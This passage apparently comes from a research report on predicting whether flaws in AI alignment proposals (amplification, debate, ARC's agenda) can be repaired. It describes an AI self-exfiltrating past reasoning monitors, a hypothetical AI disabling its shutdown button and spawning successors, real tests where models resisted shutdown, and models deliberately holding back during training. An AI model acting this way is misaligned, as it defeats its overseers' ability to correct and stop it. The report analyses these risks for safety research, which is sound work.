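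Convincing obstructions may be harder to find in alignment than in mathematics. Tao found his by studying a simpler problem close to the real one. A participant in the discussion of his interview warned that a toy problem can mislead if it leaves out an essential part of the real system. The researcher who had cited Tao agreed, and thought this was especially true of minds, because several parts of a mind may each be able to veto an action or a change to the mind itself. A model that leaves some of them out can therefore give a completely wrong idea of what the whole will do.

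### A candidate about creative thought

The same researcher proposed an obstruction based on how minds create new ideas. On this view, creative thinking begins with processes that nobody can read, which run alongside the readable reasoning. The researcher concluded that this defeats many methods, including detecting deception, monitoring an AI's written reasoning, removing bad thoughts and nearly anything that uses reinforcement learning. They acknowledged that the example might be controversial.

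Suppose an AI thinks of a new way to copy itself out of a data centre. If the idea first appears in activity that nobody can interpret, a monitor that reads only the AI's written reasoning will miss it. But carrying out the plan may require code, notes or messages to other copies, and the monitor might catch it then. Monitoring would fail completely only if every later step were also unreadable or looked innocent.

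Anthropic's experience with cheating by its automated researchers suggests that current models' written reasoning still reveals many plans to cheat, though this doesn't show that monitoring that reasoning will keep working.

The argument needs a stronger premise to rule out tools that look inside a network, because an idea the AI hasn't put into words may still leave a pattern that such a tool can detect. The researcher would have to show that no practical tool could read the early stages of creative thought, and that reading the later stages would not be enough. Tao had a specific equation on which the whole class of proofs failed, but there is no comparable example of an AI yet. People who work on monitoring can therefore reasonably treat the argument as a serious but unproved objection and keep testing their methods.

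## Tests that look at the flaw itself

Theorems settle few of these disputes, so researchers usually have to predict whether a flaw is fatal before anyone can prove it. Some have suggested questions that might help, often while arguing about a particular proposal. Seven of those questions concern the flaw and its possible repairs. Nobody has measured how well any of them predicts the outcome.

### Does the repair shrink the difficulty or move it?

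Soares asked this about the dozen or so plans he criticised. The alignment researcher tsvibt (2022), in *Shell games*, illustrates the same worry with Bhāskara's wheel, a medieval design for a machine that would turn for ever. Its weights shift outwards on the side going down, so they pull harder than the weights going up. A critic asks what shifts them. If the wheel's own momentum does it, the wheel loses energy. The inventor replies that the weights could slide out sideways, which takes almost no work. But then something has to lift them back in near the bottom. The inventor adds a ramp to do this, but the ramp pushes back against the wheel. Each answer deals with the part under discussion but leaves the necessary work to be done by some other part.

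tsvibt suggests asking where in a plan the AI comes to understand things it didn't understand before, what determines the direction in which it pushes the world, and how much depends on human judgement. Suppose a developer claims that an AI is safe because training taught it to use its knowledge in ways people like. If the AI has to do something very new, it also has to learn something new. Either the training process is powerful enough to discover that knowledge and still safe to run, or the AI learns it later and keeps its goals while its understanding changes. Both are possible, but the developer has to choose one and defend it.

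This question would have exposed a weakness in amplification. Christiano eventually doubted that the tree of helpers could learn from large amounts of data, and asking in 2016 which part of the system learns a foreign language would have pointed to that problem. Voting among copies only partly solves amplification's composed errors, because it removes independent mistakes but leaves the shared ones for some other safeguard. Cross-examination worked much better against ambiguity in debate, because it needed only a saved copy of the debater.

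It also helps to check whether one of the plan's assumptions would solve the problem by itself. ARC often assumed that developers had a reliable detector of catastrophic actions. *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* points out that a detector as fast as the AI would assume away the whole problem, since developers could use it to block every dangerous action. ARC therefore assumed a detector too slow to check every action, such as a weaker, trusted AI with a long time to think, which still left substantial work to do. However, Matolcsi didn't think the assumption had brought ARC much closer to knowing which parts of a network an explanation should cover.

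Moving a difficulty can still be progress if it is easier to solve in its new place. tsvibt also acknowledges that a good plan may have no fixed answer to these questions, just as which beams carry a building's load can depend on where people put the furniture.

A repair that seems to remove a difficulty can solve only part of it. One researcher proposed finding the process an AI uses to search for plans and giving it a goal that people choose. He argued that this would completely solve the problem of getting a chosen goal into the AI, leaving only the choice of goal. Others replied that a powerful search relies on shortcuts suited to its old goal. For example, if you told a chess program to keep as many pawns as possible instead of winning, its tables of winning endgames would be useless.

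### Can all the repairs hold at once?

Yudkowsky's main complaint about amplification was that he couldn't find one version of it in which all of Christiano's answers held.

The complaint is hard to prove because a vague proposal can be filled in many ways. If it leaves four design choices open, with three options for each, it has 81 possible versions. A critic has to refute all of them, because the defender needs only one that works. Critics can therefore fairly ask the defender to describe one version in full, and then direct every objection at that version.

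In amplification, the obvious conflict is over the size of the pieces, because small pieces are safer for the helpers but harder to understand. In debate, cross-examination deals with ambiguity and prover-estimator debate limits the harm from obfuscated arguments, but researchers still have to combine the two. Solving exploration hacking would help only if the judge were also reliable.

Almost every unfinished proposal fails this test, so failing it is a poor reason to stop work early. Christiano was describing a research programme, in which repairs can still be replaced, and a conflict between two current repairs doesn't show that their replacements will conflict. The test is more useful when somebody wants to deploy a system, because by then all the repairs have to be in it.

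### Does the same flaw return after every patch?

Yudkowsky calls this pattern patch resistance. *Patch resistance*, a page on Arbital, a website where he explained many of his ideas about alignment, uses the term for a difficulty that most simple solutions will only recreate somewhere else.

Suppose you want an AI to have a shutdown button, so you write a shutdown function into its code. The AI can achieve its goals better if nobody switches it off, so it deletes the function. You add a million-point penalty to its goals for deleting or disabling the function. The AI then writes another program that restarts it after the shutdown. You penalise running after a shutdown, and the AI builds a separate agent to carry on its work while it is technically off.

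Each patch blocks one route and leaves the AI's reason for looking for routes. A related page, Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*, gives three conditions under which it expects this to happen:

- The AI searches for whatever best meets some criterion, such as achieving a goal.
- There are too many possible actions for anyone to be sure of listing all the close relatives of a banned one.
- Nobody has given the AI an exact account of what people value in that situation.

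Noughts and crosses doesn't meet the second condition. If you forbid the centre square, you can check the other eight and confirm that none of them is strategically almost the same as the centre. Chess has far too many positions to check this way, but it doesn't meet the third condition, because a program can have an exact definition of winning. "Don't drug people to make them happy" is a harder case, because an AI that can't use heroin may switch to cocaine, then to a new drug, then to paying people to administer heroin.

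Patch resistance doesn't mean that a problem is unsolvable. Arbital gives an example from early AI, when programmers tried to write logical rules for an alarm that either a burglar or an earthquake could set off. The rules were that an alarm means a burglar, an earthquake sets off the alarm, and an alarm during an earthquake means no burglar. After an earthquake, these rules imply both that there is a burglar and that there isn't. Programmers devised increasingly intricate logics to handle such cases, but new special cases kept appearing.

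Causal models replaced the special cases with probabilities. Suppose a burglary and an earthquake each have an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of happening tonight, and the alarm rings if and only if at least one happens. When it rings, the chance of a burglary is about 50 per cent. If you then learn there was an earthquake, the chance falls back to 1 in 1,000, because the earthquake fully explains the alarm. The endless special cases were a fatal flaw in the rule-based approach, but a different central idea could achieve the same objective.

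One reader of the page saw a more general pattern in theoretical research. A hard problem often seems to offer many promising approaches, but each has at least one part that doesn't quite work. Researchers generally can't get past such a flaw until they understand it, and after that the rest is often easy. On this view, a recurring flaw may point to what researchers need to understand.

Vivek Hebbar turned this idea into an exercise. *Consider trying Vivek Hebbar's alignment exercises* reproduces a set of October 2022 problems for people who wanted to work with him and Soares. Participants pick a proposal and apply arguments from Yudkowsky's list to it. If it looks hopeless, they name its "most fatal and unfixable issue". If it has several fatal issues, they consider whether these have "a deeper generator", meaning a common cause. They then identify the broadest class of proposals that the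 issues rule out.

Amplification's composed errors and debate's obfuscated arguments may have a common cause of this kind. Fifty rounds of amplification preserve alignment only if every round does, and a fragile argument is sound only if every step is. In both cases, someone who checks a few steps learns little about the rest. This would rule out any method that relies on checking a small sample of steps, unless it can also repair errors or identify where they are likely to be. Exploration hacking has a different cause. Training can reinforce only what a model tries, so exploration hacking threatens untrusted monitoring as well as debate.

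People can make the common cause so broad that it is no longer useful. In one published answer to Hebbar's exercise, the writer considered a plan to have an AI reason in plain English while people check the reasoning. He concluded that the plan's problems ruled out every specific proposal for training an AGI that he knew of. A reader thought several of his claims were wrong, underdefined or much too confident. Even if the writer was right, his answer doesn't help anyone choose between the proposals.

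The test can also make today's systems look harder to patch than they are. In the discussion of *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches*, a commenter said that the people who patch today's chatbots know them well enough to write fairly general patches, and to recognise when they should fix the model instead. *Why corrigibility is hard and important* describes tests in which some models resisted being shut down. When the testers told a model that allowing the shutdown mattered more than finishing its task, the resistance disappeared. This shows that a problem in today's models can look like the one in Arbital's story and still have a simple fix. It doesn't refute the story, because these models were far weaker than the AI in it.

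### Can the designer change the assumption behind the objection?

Hebbar also asks participants to look for loopholes in the objection, including set-ups that would make it invalid. In the comments on Arbital's page about unblocked strategies, for example, someone called Paul, apparently Christiano, agreed that adding penalties to an explicit goal looked hopeless. He took this as a reason not to build an AI that pursues an explicit goal, and he expected reasonable designers to avoid one. The page's author replied that AIs trained to do what people approve of would probably also end up searching for whatever scored best. That left them disagreeing about whether any very capable AI can avoid that kind of search.

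Another of Hebbar's problems removes two difficulties. Participants get a computer with unlimited speed and memory, and they don't need to specify human values because their AI only has to fill the universe with as much diamond as possible. They then list everything that is still hard. The same method shows which assumption an objection depends on. With unlimited computing power, an honest debater could check all 1,000 steps of an obfuscated argument, and developers could try every possible argument instead of waiting for a model to explore. But the problem of empirical regularities would remain, because developers would still have to decide which facts about the world an explanation may take for granted.

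Nobody has unlimited computing power, so identifying the assumption doesn't always help. It helps more with amplification, where the calculation of accumulating errors is based on the assumption that nothing restores alignment once it is lost, and developers could try to correct errors between rounds. ARC has dropped part of the assumption behind the problem of empirical regularities, because it no longer plans to treat facts about chess as unexplained, but it can't avoid real data altogether.

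A designer can avoid almost any objection to a proposal by adding enough assumptions. If debate is meant only for robust arguments, fragile ones no longer count against it, but its objective is narrower than it was in 2020. A new assumption answers an objection only if developers can make it true and the proposal keeps its original objective.

### Does the flaw grow with the AI's capability?

Arbital warns that anything developers had to patch until it worked at one level of capability will probably break badly at a much higher level. Suppose an AI can think of 1,000 harmful ways to reach its goal, and its developers' rules exclude 99 per cent of them. That leaves ten, and the AI needs only one. If a stronger AI can think of a million, rules that exclude the same share leave 10,000.

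If a patched AI behaves well for a few generations, that is only weak evidence that the patch will last, because the flaw may not be visible between failures. In Arbital's story about happiness, the developers eventually ban enough ways of drugging people that the AI goes back to helping landladies take out the rubbish, and all seems well. The AI then becomes clever enough to resist changes to its goals, and notices that it could alter people's brains directly.

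Exploration hacking fits this pattern, because a model has to know something about its training before it can deliberately avoid part of it. Ambiguity fits less well, since a cleverer liar still has to give answers that agree with those of its earlier copies, although very capable copies might learn to coordinate without communicating. For amplification, the number of rounds may matter more than the ability of any one assistant. A Redwood Research post written with Westover and Khandelwal discusses the "Alignment Drift Hypothesis", which holds that an initially aligned AI will generally become misaligned after enough successive modifications. If that is right, errors could accumulate even among assistants that hardly improve.

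Some flaws shrink as systems improve. Arbital gives the example of an early chess program that keeps moving its queen to the right edge of the board. If you forbid that, it may move the queen to the left edge for the same strange reason. A stronger program would stop without being forbidden, because it is better at pursuing an exact definition of winning.

The safeguard's capability matters too. In debate, the liar and the honest opponent both improve as models become more capable, so obfuscated arguments may become easier or harder to expose. Developers need to know whether the flaw grows faster than their ability to deal with it, and they can't learn this by testing a single generation of models.

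### Is the subproblem precise enough for an attempt to fail?

A researcher can work on a vague subproblem for years without having to admit failure. In a 2026 reply to Matolcsi, the commenter who had returned to ARC claimed that one advantage of the new plan was that it was "less ambiguous, more falsifiable", so ARC would succeed or fail sooner.

The commenter's example was a model that plays chess against a particular opponent. Suppose losing its queen makes the model 96.2 per cent less likely to win. ARC now expects its methods to predict that figure from the two programs alone, more accurately than someone could by playing out many games. Under the new plan, ARC can't excuse a failure to predict it by calling the result an empirical regularity.

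Obfuscated arguments also do well on this test. The guarantee for prover-estimator debate was precise enough for other people to find and correct an error in it. Exploration hacking is slightly harder to define precisely, but developers can measure reward and check whether their methods detect models trained to hold back. Amplification does less well. The effect of voting on independent errors can be worked out in a short calculation, but there is no agreed way to measure whether an assistant has remained corrigible.

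A precise problem may still be impossible to solve. Li and colleagues' lower bound settles a precise question about fragile arguments with a discouraging answer. Researchers may also make the easy part of a problem precise and leave the important part vague. The commenter at ARC denied that the new plan was a shell game, arguing that explaining computation is the hard part and that real data can wait. ARC could succeed with the chess programs and still learn very little about whether the commenter is right.

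### Has anyone solved a similar problem?

Christiano's optimism rests partly on a general comparison with mathematics and theoretical computer science. A comparison with one solved problem can be more informative, provided its solution doesn't depend on something the new problem lacks.

Engineers can send data almost perfectly over an unreliable connection by adding redundancy, and Christiano hoped voting would correct errors in a similar way. Redundancy works for data because most errors are independent, or at least follow a known pattern. But copies of one neural network can all make the same mistake, which voting would not correct.

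AlphaGo Zero is another encouraging comparison for amplification, but Yudkowsky offered a less encouraging one. He imagined a network that plays better Go when it runs longer, up to a point. Developers train a second network to reach the first one's conclusions immediately, then repeat the process. The networks can't keep improving this way, because the training never checks who won a game. AlphaGo Zero's training included that check, but amplification has to rely on the judgement already in the system.

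The post on alignment drift considers a comparison between an aligned AI and a warm pot in a cold room. The pot's heat is in an unusually specific arrangement, and random motion spreads it out. An aligned AI may also be in an unusually specific state that random changes would destroy. But a stove can keep the pot warm for as long as there is fuel. The comparison is therefore a reason to expect drift if nobody corrects it, but doesn't show whether people can correct it.

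Detectives question suspects separately so that they can't adjust their stories to fit. Cross-examination deals with ambiguity in much the same way, by questioning copies of a debater separately. Computer scientists have also solved a problem related to obfuscated arguments. They can rewrite a formal proof so that any error spreads through the whole text, where a few random checks will probably find it. But the rewriting requires a formal description of every step, and nobody has one for human judgement.

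### The five flaws side by side

The table reflects this report's reading of the cases, and the researchers involved might fill in many cells differently. A plus sign means the answer favours a repair, a minus sign means it counts against one, and a question mark means it is mixed or unknown.

| Question | Amplification's composed errors | Ambiguity in debate | Obfuscated arguments | Exploration hacking | Empirical regularities |
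|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the repair shrink the difficulty? | ? Independent errors only | + Yes, with saved copies | + Yes, for robust arguments | ? Much of it moves to tools for inspecting networks | ? It moves to explaining computation |
| Can all the repairs hold at once? | − Safety and understanding need different piece sizes | ? Not yet combined with prover-estimator debate | ? Not yet combined with cross-examination | ? Only with a reliable judge | ? Nobody has tried |
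| Does the flaw keep returning? | − Yes, in the team as a whole | + Not in the reported experiments | − Yes, and in amplification too | − It also threatens monitoring | − Yes, when generated data replaced real data |
| Can the designer change the assumption? | + Perhaps, by correcting errors between rounds | + Yes, by questioning earlier copies | ? Only if debaters can find likely errors | ? Only with good examples to imitate | ? For logical facts, but not for real data |
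| Does it grow with capability? | ? It grows with the number of rounds | ? Probably not, unless copies coordinate | ? Both debaters improve | − Probably | ? There is more to explain, but explanations can grow too |
| Can an attempt fail clearly? | ? For voting, but not for corrigibility | + Yes | + Yes | + Mostly | ? For computation, but not yet for real data |
| Has anyone solved a similar problem? | ? For independent errors | + Yes | ? For formal proofs | − No close match | ? Gradient descent makes similar choices |

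Ambiguity has the most plus signs, and it is the only one of the five flaws for which researchers found a repair that kept the original objective. It differs from all the others on two questions, whether the flaw keeps returning and whether anyone has solved a similar problem. This may suggest that these questions are the best predictors, but it does not establish that.

The table can't support that conclusion. It contains one solved flaw and none that anyone has shown to be fatal to every version of its proposal. The other four are unresolved or only partly solved, so a minus sign may turn out to be wrong. Even if all five outcomes were known, seven questions would be a lot for so few cases. If a coin toss decided the answer to each question for each flaw, there would be about a 20 per cent chance that at least one question matched all five outcomes.

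Hindsight makes this worse. Anyone who knows that cross-examination worked will easily think of detectives as a precedent, and may not look as hard for a precedent for exploration hacking. Greenblatt also picked proposals whose flaws people had argued about, so his examples leave out problems that somebody fixed quickly and ideas that everyone dropped immediately.

### Scoring flaws before the outcome is known

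In a better test, people would judge flaws while the outcome is still unknown. The organisers would collect objections soon after somebody raised them. For each one, they would write down the proposal's objective, its central idea and what would count as a repair. Some forecasters would answer the seven questions and then estimate the chance of a repair within, say, three years. Others would estimate it without seeing the questions, to show whether the questions help. A panel that hadn't seen the forecasts would decide whether each flaw had been repaired.

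Forecasters could assess some existing objections by estimating the chance that someone publishes a debate protocol that handles both ambiguity and obfuscated arguments, or the chance that ARC matches sampling on most of the larger networks in AlgZoo.

The organisers could score each estimate by the square of its error, with lower scores being better. Someone who gave a repair an 80 per cent chance would score 0.04 if it appeared and 0.64 if it didn't. Always answering 50 per cent would score 0.25. Twenty settled cases would be enough to distinguish a good forecaster from someone flipping a coin, who would get 15 or more right only about 2 per cent of the time. Comparing the seven questions with one another would take many more cases.

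People have already tried parts of this. *Task* offers a bounty for examples of Yudkowsky explaining why an approach is doomed, so that someone could try to predict his reply using only the information he had at the time. That would test whether people can predict Yudkowsky, who may himself be wrong. The answers to Hebbar's exercises might be more useful, because participants had to say whether more work on their own repair would lead to a solution or run into a fundamental obstacle. If those answers from 2022 still exist, somebody could begin to score them now.

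ARC made a forecast of this kind about its own work. It planned to define what an explanation is, find explanations for important behaviour, and check whether a particular result happened because of a given explanation. ARC thought finding explanations was likely the main technical risk, had some intuition for why the other two steps should be possible, and expected significant progress within six months. By 2025, Matolcsi thought the attempts at a formal definition hadn't got very far, and the tool for checking results still has no clear design. But nobody can score the forecast properly, because ARC didn't say what would count as significant progress.

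Even a careful test would be hard to interpret when nobody repairs a flaw by the deadline, because a repair may be impossible or people may have worked on something else. The organisers would need to record how much effort each problem received. They should also keep the forecasts private until the deadline, since a published forecast of failure could discourage people who might have found a repair.

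## Tests that look at progress and at the people judging

A commenter on Greenblatt's post suspected that many people dismiss an idea within an hour and many others cling to one for over a year. If so, whether someone judges a flaw fatal may depend more on how they came to the idea than on the flaw itself.

The commenter suggested two explanations. People may reject other people's ideas too readily and doubt their own too little. Or they may be too inclined to continue what they are already doing rather than start on an idea they have just heard. The second explanation involves both the effort of starting something new and the sunk cost fallacy, which means treating time already spent as a reason to spend more, even though that time can't be recovered.

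The two explanations have different implications for people who join somebody else's project. Matolcsi spent 15 months on a plan that was largely Christiano's, then left because he no longer believed in it, which fits the first explanation better than the second. Christiano lost faith in amplification as a complete solution after working on it for years, and this fits neither explanation. But both men wrote publicly about changing their minds, and people who never do so are harder to count.

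Continuing with an old idea is sometimes reasonable. Suppose a researcher has a 6 per cent chance each year of solving her current problem. She would have a 10 per cent chance each year of solving a different one, but only after six months of reading. Staying gives her a slightly better chance over the next year, 6 per cent against about 5, but switching gives her a better chance over two years, about 15 per cent against 12. The years she has already spent matter only if they affect those chances.

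Quick rejection can also be reasonable, since nobody can spend a year on every idea. But an hour's thought usually supports only the conclusion "I won't work on this", which is much weaker than "this can't work".

### What failed attempts show

Suppose a problem has a 50 per cent chance of being solvable, and that if it is, a team has a 30 per cent chance of solving it each year. A solvable problem then has a 0.7³, or 34.3 per cent, chance of still being unsolved after three years of work, while an unsolvable one is certain to be. After three years without a solution, the probability that the problem is solvable is therefore 0.343/(0.343 + 1), or about 26 per cent. One hour without a solution, in a 2,000-hour working year, lowers the probability only from 50 per cent to about 49.996 per cent.

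Failing for an hour is almost no evidence that a problem is unsolvable. Three years of failure are substantial evidence in this example, but they still leave about one chance in four that the problem is solvable.

The result depends heavily on the assumed yearly chance of 30 per cent. If it were 5 per cent, three fruitless years would lower the probability that the plan can work only to 46 per cent. A persistent researcher can therefore explain away a long failure by saying that hard problems take decades. But this also removes much of the reason to work on the plan now, because the chance of success in the fourth year falls from about 7.7 per cent to 2.3 per cent.

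The example also assumes that each year brings a fresh attempt that is as good as the last. In *Research as a stochastic decision process*, the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt (2018) describes spending months on different approaches before realising that they were all failing for the same reason, although he had enough information to see this within a couple of weeks. Three years of attempts that share a flaw in this way may be little more informative than one attempt. He also warns that someone who tries one version of a broad idea may have tested only 0.1 per cent of the possible versions.

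An hour of thought can be enough to reject an approach if it produces an argument that the approach can't work. Once Armstrong and Mindermann had proved that behaviour and simplicity alone can't reveal a person's preferences, nobody needed to spend three years trying to infer them that way. When Steinhardt is pessimistic about an approach, including one of his own, he takes that as a good reason to try to show that it can't work. If he tries and fails, he often becomes more optimistic. This practice is useful for people who reject ideas quickly.

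### Do the repairs lead to anything new?

The calculation ignores any useful results that researchers may get in three years without finding a solution. In *Science and Pseudoscience*, the philosopher Imre Lakatos (1973) proposed a way to judge whether a line of work is making progress. He was responding to Karl Popper, who thought scientists should be willing to say in advance what observation would refute their theory. Lakatos objected that good scientists often keep a theory that the facts contradict. When Newton published his theory of gravitation, astronomers already knew it could not properly explain the motion of the Moon.

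Lakatos therefore judged whole research programmes. A programme is a series of theories with the same "hard core" of central claims, surrounded by a "protective belt" of other assumptions that scientists can change when a prediction fails. If a planet strays from its expected path, a Newtonian can keep the law of gravitation and suppose that an unseen planet is pulling on it.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos*, Lakatos called a research programme progressive if each new theory predicts facts that earlier theories and rival programmes did not, and some of those predictions come true. He called other programmes degenerating. Proposing the unseen planet is potentially a progressive repair, because astronomers can calculate where to look for it. Lakatos contrasted Newton's programme with Marxism, which predicted that the first socialist revolution would happen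 in the most industrially developed society. When it happened in Russia instead, Marxists offered an explanation, but in his view they never successfully predicted a surprising fact.

A safety proposal also has a central idea that its supporters keep and other parts that they replace, but much of the theory behind these proposals doesn't predict observations. Lakatos faced the same difficulty when he criticised Rudolf Carnap, a philosopher who wanted to measure how strongly evidence supports a scientific theory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Carnap's programme looked busy because he kept solving subproblems, but he ended up writing technical papers about drawing coloured balls from an urn. Lakatos thought a programme was degenerating if its researchers solved only problems they had created while trying to solve the original one.

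Amplification shows some of this pattern. Voting was meant to correct errors that came from combining many helpers, and meta-execution protected the individual helpers but left the team open to attack. Debate looks more progressive. Work on obfuscated arguments led to new protocols and a proof about which arguments are hard to check, which is informative even for people who don't use debate. Experiments also partly confirmed that training an AI against a critic makes it less likely to fool a weak judge.

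ARC is harder to classify. Its algorithm for random networks is a new result, but Matolcsi fears that ARC's work on simple mathematical tasks avoids the questions that worry him most. If he is right, those tasks may be ARC's equivalent of the coloured balls. Extending a method from random networks to explain trained ones would be good evidence against his concern.

Lakatos's test can give the wrong answer for years. In 1974 Peter Urbach, with Lakatos's encouragement, argued that environmental explanations of group differences in IQ scores were degenerating compared with hereditary ones. In 1987 James Flynn reported large differences in scores between generations. The people with higher scores were the children and grandchildren of those with lower ones, so heredity could not explain the differences, and the environmental programme became the stronger of the two.

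Lakatos allowed for such reversals. He said that a new programme may need decades to become progressive, and that it isn't dishonest to stay with a degenerating one as long as the record is public. His friend Paul Feyerabend thought this created a dilemma. If scientists must abandon degenerating programmes, they will abandon some that would have recovered, but if they may continue, they have no rule for when to stop, which is hardly different from letting them do whatever they like. Lakatos replied that he was appraising programmes, not advising scientists, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the dilemma is still unanswered.

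AI safety researchers may not have decades to wait for a recovery, but they can keep the record public. For example, ARC supported Matolcsi in writing his criticisms, so outsiders can read about the plan's weak points from someone who worked on it.

### Different odds for the same plan

In 2025, Matolcsi estimated that ARC's ambitious agenda had a roughly 0 per cent chance of working. He reported that people at ARC usually put the chance at 10 to 20 per cent. Christiano put it at 10 per cent in August 2026.

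These estimates may not refer to the same outcome. Christiano's requires ARC to succeed before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers obsolete. ARC must also be able to find explanations automatically and efficiently, apply its methods to models trained on real data, and use the resulting estimates to answer questions that sampling can't. Matolcsi didn't say what deadline his colleagues had in mind, and the plan has changed since he left. The figures therefore don't show that ARC has become less confident.

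These estimates also come from people who chose to stay or leave partly because of what they believed about the plan. If pessimists leave, the average estimate among those who remain will stay high, even if many people have tried the plan and given up on it. Asking former researchers as well as current ones would give an outsider a better idea of how working on the plan affects people's confidence in it.

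Matolcsi knew the plan well, but he says he never managed to present it in a way that sounded right to Christiano and Mark Xu, who understood it most fully. He may have rejected a different plan from theirs. The plan may also have been too vague for anyone else to learn. Critics should be able to describe a proposal to its supporters' satisfaction, but they can only do so if the supporters explain it clearly enough.

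He was mostly concerned that the agenda was extremely ambitious and that ARC had almost nothing in place. He compared it to building a bridge across the Atlantic, with one team laying bricks in Liverpool and another laying the road in New York. He also thought parts of the agenda might be impossible, but his estimate doesn't rest on a proof that they are.

He admitted that 0 per cent might sound overconfident. But he said that if he chose a higher figure only to avoid overconfidence, he would "Pascal-mug" himself into working at ARC. Pascal's mugging is a thought experiment in which a tiny chance of an enormous benefit outweighs every ordinary consideration. He can't mean zero literally, though, because no evidence can change a probability of exactly zero, and he has named results that would give him hope.

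### When a probable failure is worth attempting

Christiano thinks ARC's work over the next few years might reduce the risk of an AI takeover by a couple of per cent in relative terms, for example from 20 per cent to 19.6 per cent.

An unlikely success could produce a figure of this size. If, to use invented numbers, ARC's work now raises the chance of eventual success by four percentage points, and success would halve the risk, the expected reduction is 2 per cent of the risk (0.04 × 0.5). If the work raised the chance of success by only 0.4 points, a risk of 20 per cent would fall to 19.96 per cent.

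People can accept Christiano's figures, expect ARC to fail, and still disagree about whether to work there. If a takeover killed all eight billion people, reducing its probability by 0.4 points would save 32 million lives on average. But a researcher who could reduce the risk by 0.5 points in another job should take that job. Christiano believes very few other options are as good as ARC. He adds that if every safety project with similar resources were equally promising, some would succeed and the total risk would fall a lot. For example, if 50 projects each independently removed 2 per cent of the remaining risk, they would lower it from 20 per cent to about 7.3 per cent.

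The comparison with other jobs also weakens Matolcsi's worry about Pascal's mugging. A 1 per cent chance of success would not oblige him to work at ARC, because other safety work has the same enormous stakes and may have better odds.

### Deciding in advance what would count as failure

If ARC fails, we will learn very little about whose estimate was better. Someone who initially found Christiano's 10 per cent and Matolcsi's 0 per cent equally credible should still give Christiano's about a 47 per cent chance of being right after the failure, because he also expected ARC to fail. Intermediate results could show much sooner which estimate is better.

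Christiano says that if ARC's approach fails, there is a significant probability that ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months, between February and August 2027. He doesn't name a result that would settle the question by then. In ARC's *Mike's-Eye View*, Winer describes results that would count for or against the approach, but he gives no date. He says ARC doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial example of how to identify structure and use it to improve an estimate. He says good examples in simple models of computation would be a huge win, and continued failure "will be a huge red flag". Matolcsi also sets no deadline for the result he said would give him hope, a single method that explains several networks trained on different tasks.

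Together these suggest a condition that outsiders could check, namely that ARC has such a method by August 2027. Suppose the plan has a 10 per cent chance of being workable, and that a workable plan would meet the condition half the time and an unworkable one a tenth of the time. Success would raise the chance that the plan is workable to about 36 per cent, and failure would lower it to about 6 per cent. If the benefit of the work fell in proportion after a failure, Christiano's 0.4 points would become about 0.23, and a researcher with another job worth 0.3 points should switch.

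With a longer deadline, a workable plan might have a 95 per cent chance of meeting the condition. Failure would then lower the probability that the plan is workable from 10 per cent to about 0.6 per cent. A short deadline gives earlier information, but missing it is weaker evidence against the plan. ARC would also need to decide beforehand what counts as an explanation and which networks to include, or its supporters and critics could disagree about whether it had passed.

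### Which part to attempt first

Researchers can often learn sooner that a plan will fail by changing the order of the work. On projects where every part has to succeed, Steinhardt used to start with the easiest part, then reach the hardest and discover an obstacle that made him scrap the whole plan. Starting with the riskiest part avoids this, but a risky part may still be a poor place to start if it is very slow. His rule is to start with whatever gives the most information per unit of time.

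In one of his examples, an easy part takes 30 minutes and has a 90 per cent chance of success, while a hard part takes four hours and has a 40 per cent chance. If failures appear only at the end of a part, starting with the easy part saves four hours in one case out of ten, or 24 minutes on average. Starting with the hard part saves 30 minutes in six cases out of ten, or 18 minutes on average, so the easy part should come first.

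If failures can appear at any time during the work, Steinhardt ranks the parts by their failure rate, ln(1/p)/t, where p is the chance of success and t is the time needed. The rate is about 0.21 per hour for the easy part and 0.23 for the hard one, so the hard part should now come first. He made little progress for more than a year before working this way, then finished a project every four months on average. He says other changes helped too, so his experience is only weak evidence for the rule.

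ARC's decision to explain networks in purely mathematical settings before turning to real data fits this rule if the plan is most likely to fail at the first task. The commenter who had returned to ARC believes it is, while Matolcsi expected the plan to fail on real data. Suppose explaining the networks would take two years and has a 30 per cent chance of success, while handling real data would take six months. Someone who gives the second task an 80 per cent chance of success gets failure rates of about 0.6 per year for the networks and 0.45 for real data, and should start with the networks. Someone who gives it a 10 per cent chance gets a rate of 4.6 per year for real data, and should start there.

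ARC could also divide its effort between the two tasks, and one of its researchers agreed in 2025 that both were worth some work. One of Steinhardt's techniques could help. When one component is hard to build, he temporarily replaces it with a version that cheats, so that he can test the others.

ARC has explained a few tiny networks by hand. It could train similar networks on data that includes some arbitrary facts, explain them by hand too, and check whether its preference for simple facts distinguishes between what the network took from the data and what it computes. If this failed even on tiny networks, ARC would know before spending years automating the search for explanations. But success would not show that an automated search is feasible, because people would have found these explanations themselves.
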